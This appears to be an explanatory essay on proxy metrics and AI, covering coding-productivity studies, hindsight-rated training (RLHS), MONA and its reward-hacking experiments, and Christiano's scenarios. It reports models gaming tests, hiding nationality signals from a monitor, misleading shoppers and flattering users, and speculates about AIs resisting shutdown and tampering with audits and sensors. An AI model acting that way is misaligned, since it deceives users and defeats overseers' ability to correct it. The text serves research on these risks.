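Studies of AI coding tools cover a longer chain of measures, from how fast programmers feel to whether anyone uses their software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) addresses the start of that chain, comparing how fast developers felt with how long they took. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers, at METR, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

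Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%. In this setting, a survey of satisfied programmers would therefore have indicated a speedup when there was a slowdown. The measured times were also self-reported, but the developers reported them task by task, which is easier than judging how AI had affected their speed overall.

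Becker and colleagues measured how long developers took to complete tasks defined in advance, because the usual measures of output are easy to inflate. AI can write longer code that does the same thing, and a developer can split one piece of work into several. But their measure became harder to interpret within a year. METR (2026) described a follow-up, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

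METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were often the ones where AI would have helped most. Some developers left tasks unfinished if they couldn't use AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR calls its central estimate "a bad proxy" for the real effect on these developers, though it believes AI was speeding them up more by early 2026 than a year before.

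Even a perfect measure of how long work takes would omit the value of that work. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but increasing the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. These are perceptions, and the 2025 trial is a good reason to doubt them. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

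#### Pull requests and code review

In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to check before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results, using 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers.

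Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had increased the number by a factor of about 1.46. They checked whether developers had gamed the target by splitting up their work, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, and very small ones had become less common. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than pull requests as a whole, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new code.

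The company's other measures looked stable. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes, called reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. A revert is evidence that something was wrong with a change, but people have to notice a fault before they can reverse it, and the company's staff were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate has a similar weakness, because a high rate means less once approval is easier to get.

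He and colleagues also found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They take all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Slower problems, such as code that nobody on the staff understands, might not cause trouble until after the study ended. The target of doubling merged pull requests, which the company met, may therefore have been a good proxy or a failing one, and the company's own count couldn't show which.

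#### Releases and downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the chain further with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete lines of code and for interactive agents that write and edit code alongside the programmer. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version published for others to use.

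| Measure | Line completion | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits rose 180% and releases 30% when they add the effects of later generations of tools to those of earlier ones. Every measure rose, so on this evidence lines of code didn't fail as a proxy for releases. But a manager who expected eight times as much code to mean eight times as much software would greatly overestimate the gain.

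Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage. Code needs testing and review before release, so extra code adds little if reviewers have no extra time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the group of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company kept up by handing much of the review to machines. So if the gap between code and releases closes, AI may be reviewing code well, or people may have stopped checking it.

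More software is being released, but its total early use hasn't increased. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total early use in any of the marketplaces they examined. They can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them.

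Demirer and colleagues also argue that the additional apps aren't serving small groups of users better, because a growing share reach hardly anyone. That doesn't quite follow, because the number of apps that find a modest audience can rise even as their share falls. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Ratings and downloads are also imperfect proxies for value, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Someone can download a free app and never open it, and a small program that a hospital uses every day may never appear in an app store.

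### Where a chain of outcomes should end

Regular use of an app is better evidence of its value than downloads are. The time it saves is better evidence still, though the value of that time depends on what people do with it. The search for a better measure should end at something people want for its own sake, but it can end sooner if no later result could plausibly change the decision.

CAST could use deaths as its final measure for two reasons. Patients took the drugs to stay alive, so deaths directly measured whether the drugs served that purpose. And no plausible improvement in comfort could have justified more than doubling the death rate of patients who had few or no symptoms. But if a cancer drug adds two months of life and has severe side effects, quality of life could easily change the decision to use it, so a trial should measure that as well as survival.

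Effects on outcomes further down the chain take longer to appear and are harder to measure precisely. Interactive agents raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%, so the effect on releases is less than a fifth as large. If the two measures varied equally from one developer to the next, a study would need about thirty times as many developers to detect the effect on releases as clearly. Changes in prices or competitors may completely hide an effect on a company's profits. If a study can't detect a difference in an outcome, that outcome is no use for the decision, even if it is exactly what people want.

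A later outcome isn't always closer to the objective. The support company could measure whether customers are still with it after two years, rather than whether it billed them correctly after six months. But customers stay for many reasons, including the trouble of leaving, and the company's aim was to solve their problems. It would do better to check a sample of customers after six months to see whether their problems have come back and whether they are on the cheapest tariff that suits them. This would also catch unnecessarily expensive tariffs, which a check of billing accuracy would miss.

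It often makes sense to stop at the last outcome that arrives in time and that nobody has had a reason to distort. The follow-on grades at the Air Force Academy qualify because they came within a few terms and didn't affect the introductory professors' results. If the academy began promoting professors based on those grades, it would need another check.

### The objection that everything is a proxy

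A sceptic could argue that if every outcome is a proxy, the company has no reason to prefer an audit after six months to the ratings it already collects. Death counts leave out quality of life. A questionnaire about quality of life leaves out whatever its questions don't cover, and people who have been ill for years may give a good rating to a life they would once have found unbearable.

Some measures mislead much more easily than others, so the conclusion doesn't follow, though the premise may well be true. A rating will mislead the company about the double charge if the customer is unaware of her second account when the chat ends. The audit will mislead it only if a reviewer overlooks the second charge with her bills and both accounts in front of him, which can happen but will be far less common.

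People can also rank two measures by asking which one they would give up if the two disagreed. When CAST found fewer extra heartbeats but more deaths, the deaths took priority, because patients and doctors had cared about the extra beats only because they thought the beats led to deaths. If people care about one measure only for the sake of another, the second is the better test, even if it is also imperfect.

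The sceptic is right about some pairs. A patient may value a longer life and a more comfortable one, each for its own sake. If a drug improves one and worsens the other, no further measurement will make one of them the real outcome. The trial can report both, and patients with the same facts can reasonably choose differently. The problem is harder in the Texas results, because some students gained and others lost. More data could show how much each group gained or lost, but somebody would still have to decide whether the gains were worth the losses.

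A deeper form of the objection is that these rankings depend on people's judgement of what they want, which may be mistaken. This is the regress of evaluators again. It is a reason to stay open to correction, but not to go back to the ratings, which also depend on a customer's judgement, made before she has seen her next bill.

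## Training a system on later consequences instead of immediate ratings

The company could ask customers to rate the support assistant a month after the chat, instead of at the end of it, and train the assistant on those ratings. A quick refund that left a second subscription running would then get a low rating, and training would make such refunds less common. Because the ratings would reflect later consequences, training could correct the assistant without anyone having to work out what had gone wrong.

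### Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue for using this approach on a much larger scale. Both are prominent researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. They object to human prejudgement, their term for having an expert score a system's proposal before anyone has tried it. An expert who reads a cake recipe has to guess how the cake will taste, but someone who eats a slice can report it. Silver and Sutton call the eater's report a grounded reward because it depends on what the action did. Grounded rewards can also come from instruments that measure heart rate, carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material.

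Silver and Sutton are mainly concerned with what systems can achieve. If a system earns reward only for what experts already approve of, it can't learn a strategy that the experts undervalue. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. But a proof checker is an unusually reliable source of reward, because any formal proof that passes it is valid. The other possible signals Silver and Sutton list include exam results, profit and likes, which are all proxies.

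Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to guide which signals a system maximises. If a user asked for help getting fitter, for example, a neural network could combine her heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied she said she was. Developers could therefore correct a bad reward by trial and error, though Silver and Sutton accept that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

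The correction depends on the user's satisfaction, so it works only if she notices that something is wrong. A customer who doesn't know that her tariff is needlessly expensive would report no problem, so the network would not change the reward.

### Byrnes's reply

A capable system could also game measurements of the world, as the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes points out in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the system could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward counts hours of sleep, it could drug the user. Byrnes says he is simplifying the proposal, since Silver and Sutton would let the user's complaints change the reward.

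Byrnes's more serious objection is that the loop of trial and correction Wentworth describes will eventually fail. He expects it to keep working for some time, but thinks it will break down once a system can plan well enough to treat being switched off or changed as another obstacle. Such a system could behave well while it gathered resources and copied itself elsewhere. A penalty would then come too late, because the developers would no longer control the system.

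Byrnes is talking about future agents that learn nearly everything through reinforcement learning, and he doesn't think the same of current language models, which pick up much of their behaviour from human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2* he predicts that gaming will return as a serious problem because developers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. A neural network that interprets a plain request, as Silver and Sutton propose, may be less brittle than hand-written code, but it still relies on what the sensors record.

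One possible answer to Byrnes is that developers will have to prevent gaming anyway, since nobody would buy a fitness assistant that shakes the tracker. This argument is convincing for the paint shaker, but much less so for gaming that customers wouldn't notice.

### Simulated hindsight in a shopping task

A chatbot can mislead people without any of the planning ability that worries Byrnes. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues tested whether hindsight would make a shopping chatbot more honest. The experiment worked as follows:

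1. A shop offers three products, such as televisions. The chatbot knows the price and eight features of each. The customer can't see the features and has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution.
2. The customer questions the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A rater in the customer's position compares this service with another shop's and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers of the kind that raters prefer.

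Liang and colleagues varied what the rater knew at step 3. In the immediate condition, the rater saw only the conversation. In the main hindsight condition, the rater first learned whether the chosen product had the required feature.

They measured true usefulness separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If the customer requires 8K resolution and two televisions have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

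With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while usefulness fell. Llama-2-7B, a small language model, ended with average scores of 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for usefulness, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero for usefulness, so at least 71% of customers must have bought a product that lacked the feature they needed. On average, customers would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised usefulness to 0.18, a large improvement that was still far below the score of 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

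In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the shop's data didn't specify it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did have it. An enthusiastic description can change what a rater expects of a television without changing what it can do. Because the simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot couldn't increase its reward by inflating expectations. The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model to simulate outcomes, average usefulness was still 0.12.

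Next, 200 people recruited online each used one of two chatbots based on another small model. They gave one rating after deciding what to buy and another after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and these choices determined the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
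| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

### What the simulation leaves untested

In training, a language model played the customers and the raters and supplied the consequences. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but ten is a small sample. The 200 real people were acting as customers in a study that took about five minutes.

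Simulated raters learned the outcome immediately from a clear statement about the feature that mattered. Real customers may have to wait a month, and by then some will have forgotten the chat or left. A simulation also includes only the consequences its model can predict. If the model had no data on the double-charged customer's second account, the simulation would show that the refund had solved her problem.

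Hindsight also misses losses that the outcome doesn't reveal. *RLHS* gives the example of a customer who needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models have them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. Its racks do adjust, so she has no reason to complain and never learns that she could have saved $180. The paper describes the chatbot as withholding information, but its claim was false. In the human study, people who bought nothing also received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase wouldn't have found out.

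Liang and colleagues also tried giving the rater full information about all the products, which aligned satisfaction with usefulness. A shop could provide that information because it knows its own stock, but a doctor usually can't tell a patient how another treatment would have turned out.

Seeing further ahead makes hindsight ratings more reliable, and Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that remains. If the rater sees outcomes up to N steps ahead, the comparison between two ways of advising the customer can be wrong by at most:

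γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in a single step, and γ is the weight that the customer gives each step relative to the one before. The error shrinks towards zero as N grows, but it can do so slowly. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, a rater who sees the month of the chat and the next one could still be missing 98% of the total weight. After five years, the rater could still be missing 54%. This is a worst case, since most billing problems appear much sooner. The proof also assumes that the rater sees everything that matters up to that point, but the buyer of the dishwasher didn't.

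### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose nearly the opposite in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which keeps later outcomes out of the reward. They worry that a system rewarded for later outcomes will learn any series of steps that leads to a good score, including one that people wouldn't recognise as cheating. They call this multi-step reward hacking when no single step would be enough to get the score.

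Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits the action only with its own reward and an overseer's approval:

- Ordinary training maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
- MONA maximises r₁ + a₁

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, and γ is again the weight given to later steps. The approval, a₁, is the overseer's estimate of how useful the current step will be later. She can think as far ahead as she likes, but she has to give her approval before she sees what happens. The system can still learn long plans, provided she can see how each step helps.

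In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic rater checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for points that the code earned later, so the model gained nothing from easy tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score but wrote better code.

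In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to lend. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but wrote that an English teacher with identical finances needed careful consideration. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. Under MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made no difference, and the decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

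The third was a simple grid game in which the system was supposed to push one block into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the game. With a long enough planning horizon, the system learned to obstruct the camera and push in two blocks for double the reward, but with MONA it didn't.

These are small, artificial tasks, and Farquhar and colleagues chose them because cheating was possible. They also built an auction game in which two agents could collude. The agents never settled into collusion under ordinary training, so the game couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

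The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variation on the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the lending decision, and the result determined the approval for the rewriting step. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a concrete way that hindsight feedback can fail, and they name the method in *RLHS*. The two sets of results are compatible because the shopping chatbot couldn't change what its rater would learn about the television, whereas the loan model could influence the decision that produced its score.

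### The costs of ignoring outcomes

MONA loses strategies whose value no overseer can foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who judged that move before seeing the rest of the game would probably have rejected it. The size of the loss depends on how well the overseer judges each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would lose nothing if the overseer's approval perfectly reflected how well things could go after each step. If approval accurately reflected how well an expert would do from there, the system would do at least as well as the expert.

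The MONA paper advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, arguing that people could still find and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. It notes that such fixes require people to recognise the bad behaviour, find a change that removes it, and replace the system before it does serious damage.

MONA also does nothing about cheating that takes only one step. Flattery earns approval as soon as the overseer reads it, so MONA wouldn't have prevented the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

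### Rating the support assistant after thirty days

If the customer rated the chat thirty days later, and the next bill had arrived by then, they would see the double charge, know it was wrong and give a low rating. The assistant could then earn higher ratings by asking about other accounts, even if this made the chat longer. Customers would also notice when the assistant had announced a refund but never issued it.

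A rating after thirty days wouldn't catch the expensive tariff, because the customer still wouldn't know that a cheaper one would have suited her. Waiting a year might not help either. The company could work out what she should have paid and tell her before asking for a rating, but it may not want to tell customers it overcharged them. A customer may also be satisfied after the assistant wrongly refused her a refund, if she believed its explanation. The rating would also miss anything that goes wrong after thirty days, such as a discount that runs out in the fourth month.

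A delayed reward could also teach the assistant to discourage complaints. If it loses reward whenever a customer gets back in touch within thirty days, it can avoid the loss by solving her problem or by telling her that refunds take six weeks to appear. If the delayed reward is her rating, the assistant could tell her during the chat that overlapping charges are normal for a month or two, and she would then think the second charge was expected. Nobody would have to intend this, because training reinforces any reply that keeps customers quiet. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar argument about far more powerful systems, which might learn to produce outcomes that only look good in hindsight. The support assistant is hypothetical, but the loan task shows that ordinary training can find such indirect tricks.

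Learning would also be slower. If the company waited for each batch of ratings before retraining the assistant, it could retrain at most about twelve times a year. Unrelated events such as price rises would make the ratings noisier, so the company would need more chats to detect an improvement. Silver and Sutton see an advantage in such delays, because the time needed to observe physical consequences may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

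If the company used MONA, a supervisor would score each reply on whether it was likely to keep the customer's problem solved. The assistant would get no reward next month for having persuaded the customer not to complain, though a careless supervisor might approve the remark about overlapping charges as reassuring. But the supervisor in the original story approved the refund because she didn't think of a second account. Unless something prompted her to do so, the double charge would remain under MONA.

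As a compromise, people could learn from the consequences and then change what they approve. The company could follow up a sample of chats after thirty days, discover that second accounts cause repeat charges, and tell supervisors to reward the assistant for checking for them. This is less strict than MONA because outcomes still influence approval, though only through a rule that somebody understands. However, the company would miss any improvement that nobody could explain.

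It would also keep the thirty-day results as a more independent check. If the company trained on those results directly, it would need another check, such as the six-month audit.

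## Scenarios in which measured outcomes improve while hidden quantities decline

A six-month audit catches repeat charges and expensive tariffs because somebody thought to check for them. Suppose customers who leave every question to the assistant gradually lose the ability to read their own bills. They could become less able to notice an overcharge even as ratings, repeat contacts and audit results all improved. Their understanding of their bills would be a hidden quantity, a part of the true objective that no current measure tracks.

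A hidden quantity doesn't have to decline. It is most at risk when it competes for resources with something people measure.

### Effort moves towards measured goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a world with several goods that people value and limited resources for producing them. People have a machine maximize a proxy that measures only some of these goods. At first the machine may be able to raise the proxy by eliminating waste. Once every resource is in use, it can produce more of a measured good only by taking resources from another good, and taking them from an unmeasured good doesn't lower the proxy.

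For a small example, suppose people have ten units of effort to divide between a measured good and an unmeasured one, and that:

true value = √measured + √unmeasured

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on a good adds less than the one before. The proxy is only the first term.

| Effort on measured good | Effort on unmeasured good | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
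| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving all the effort to the measured good raises the proxy by 41% and lowers true value by 29%. Most of the loss comes at the end. Moving the first unit of effort lowers true value by 0.02 and moving the last lowers it by 0.84, so even someone who could measure true value directly might miss the early decline.

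People can also come to trust the proxy before it fails. If they start with two units on the measured good and eight on the other, true value rises from 4.24 to 4.47 as they move towards an even split. It then falls as they shift more units to the measured good, and is back at 4.24 when they have eight units on the measured good and two on the other.

Growth in total effort can hide the loss completely. If effort doubles to twenty units and all of it goes to the measured good, true value is √20, or 4.47, the same as with five units on each good. People comparing the present with the past would find no overall decline, although splitting the twenty units evenly would have produced a true value of 6.32.

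Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that uses an AI system to recommend content. Its designers care about four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. In the simulation, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two goods the designers choose. The best possible result is 5 of each good, for a total of 20. If the system pursues two goods equally and the others fall to zero, it gets about 7.1 of each of the two, for a total of 14.1.

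All of this assumes that improving the measured good makes unmeasured ones worse. A hospital that measures infections and improves its cleaning may also make its wards more pleasant, even though nobody measures that. The model applies once people or machines have made all the improvements that don't make something else worse, and it can't show how close a real institution is to that point.

### When a neglected good makes people worse off

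The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is more alarming than these examples. It gives conditions under which pursuing any proxy that omits something will eventually push true value below any level one cares to name. The central condition is that, for every level of value u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact

Here s is a state of the world, U(s) is its true value, and C(s) ≤ 0 means there are enough resources to bring it about. A compact set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. So if people kept pushing the world in one direction, they would eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The theorem also requires that an omitted good can fall far enough to cause the damage.

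Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a proxy can satisfy it and still leave people better off, as with the people who start with 2 each of happiness and beauty and maximise happiness. They gain overall because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any scale of value that has a lowest point, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the ten-unit example, value can't fall below zero, but people still lose 29% of it.

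Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted good.
- Actual Balance: people start with more than the minimum of some omitted good, and every possible state with only the minimum of that good is worse than where they started.

Maximising the proxy never produces the best result under Minimal Balance, and under Actual Balance it eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The ten-unit example meets both conditions. A split of the ten units that includes none of the unmeasured good is worth at most 3.16, and every split that includes some of each good is worth more.

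If the effort doubles to twenty units, Minimal Balance still holds but Actual Balance doesn't, because people can now neglect the unmeasured good completely and be exactly as well off as before. Neth defines two measures of loss. The ideal proxy loss compares the result with the best possible state and is 6.32 − 4.47 = 1.85. The actual proxy loss compares it with the starting point and is zero. So a growing economy could fall nearly a third short of the best possible outcome while leaving people no worse off than before.

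Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the decline by repeatedly changing the proxy to track whichever good would add the most value if increased by one unit. With eight units of the measured good and two of the other, one more unit adds 0.17 if it goes to the measured good and 0.32 if it goes to the unmeasured one, so the proxy should change to track the unmeasured good. Neth objects that this requires the same information people lacked when they settled for a proxy.

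A less demanding policy is to stop optimising when things get worse, which requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. But Neth points out that people may not know even that, because the effects can be delayed and other events, such as growth, can raise or lower true value at the same time. In the twenty-unit case, growth would leave people with no reason to stop.

### Goals that people can check quickly

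Advanced AI could make the gap between measured and unmeasured goods much wider, according to Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*. His argument starts from the limits of trial and error. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If the campaigner wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no quick result will show whether a message helped. Christiano calls the first part of his essay "You get what you measure", and its argument runs roughly as follows:

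1. AI systems can search through enormous numbers of strategies, so they make it much easier to reach goals that people can measure quickly. They help less with goals that nobody can check.
2. People therefore direct these systems with proxies, such as profit for value to customers and reported crime for safety.
3. For a while, people recognise abuses, improve the proxies and ban particular tricks.
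4. Society eventually becomes too complicated for people to do this by their own reasoning. They hand the work of correction to AI systems, which pursue measurable goals too.
5. Companies then make profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. The reported figures keep improving.

Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree about whether their situation is good. The first three steps describe what already happens with many proxies, but the fourth is a prediction. The argument depends on that prediction, because people could keep correcting abuses if they could still recognise them.

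An early attempt at computer optimisation gives some reason to expect that measured outcomes could improve while hidden quantities decline. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer plan his diet. He wanted to feel full, so he told it to maximise the weight of his food, not counting water. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar a day, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. After he excluded vinegar, it recommended 200 stock cubes a day. The over-optimisation was so obvious that Dantzig could correct it before he ate anything.

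He could reject the diet because anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar isn't a meal. If his data had instead omitted a vitamin, the computer might have suggested a pleasant diet that made him ill after some months, and he would have had no reason to reject it at the start. The example therefore gives more reason for optimism about catching absurd results than about catching results that look good to the person judging them.

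### Conversations that mislead people and please them

Some people already approve of AI answers that mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that might give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their values. They called this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards.

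A Claude model rated the potential for each kind of problem as none, mild, moderate or severe in every conversation that passed an initial screening. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were plotting against him. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

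Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted, which they then recognised didn't sound like them. Many of the users who sent such messages regretted it immediately, while most of those who adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them.

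Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of problem, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs without recognising the harm, but well below average where they appeared to have acted against their values and recognised it.

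The comparison has several weaknesses. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid one. People looking for reassurance may also give higher ratings regardless of what the assistant writes. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed a user who changed his mind a week later, and they may have underestimated how often users recognised the harm.

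Training on approval doesn't have to make this worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those the model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A company that used this model would therefore have avoided the increase in such replies that raw ratings might cause, but it wouldn't have eliminated them.

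The share of problem conversations in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether this came from changes in the assistant, in who chose to give ratings, or in how willing people were to discuss personal troubles. The findings support the early steps of Christiano's argument on a small scale, but they aren't evidence that a whole society would lose the ability to correct its proxies.

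### A society that never hears bad news

In a story he wrote in 2021, Christiano describes how such a society could lose that ability even though it takes the problem seriously.

1. AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons. Their work becomes too complicated for people to assess, so people judge it by results. They know that a company pays its shareholders, that its products are popular and that their cities survive in war games.
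2. Some results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt its communications so that everything there looks fine.
3. People discover these frauds and penalise them heavily in training. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will later recognise as a fraud.
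4. People add satellites, cameras and auditors who check the other auditors. After a while, machines build and maintain most of this equipment too.
5. People can no longer tell whether a factory makes weapons or household goods without asking another AI system. They can't distinguish real warnings from false ones, and they grow used to ignoring both.
6. Finally machines disable or take over the sensors without leaving a trace in any report. People are dead or powerless, and the records show that all is well.

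Each machine in this story is trained to pursue what people will judge good in hindsight, so a good quarterly report counts for nothing if an investigation will discredit it next year. This applies the idea of training an assistant on delayed ratings to a whole economy. It works for a long time, because the easiest way to avoid a bad report next year is usually to do the work properly. But a machine can also meet its goal by preventing bad reports from ever arriving, however badly things are going.

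Better sensors can stop ordinary fraud and still increase the incentive to tamper with them. Suppose an AI system gains 10 points from a fraud but loses 100 if people discover it. If audits catch one fraud in twenty, fraud earns an average of 5 points. If better audits catch half of all frauds, fraud loses an average of 40 points, and a system that learns from penalties will stop committing it. Now suppose the system could tamper with the audits so that they caught only one fraud in a hundred. Fraud would then earn an average of 9 points. Tampering with the weak audits would add only 4 points, because the system could already earn 5 without it. Tampering with the strong audits would add 9, because the alternative is honest work, which earns nothing extra.

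The calculation assumes that tampering is possible and that nobody detects it. People could protect the audits with further checks, as they do in the story, but someone first has to think of what the existing checks might miss. Christiano imagines that this kind of insight always comes slowly, while the machines' activities change faster and faster.

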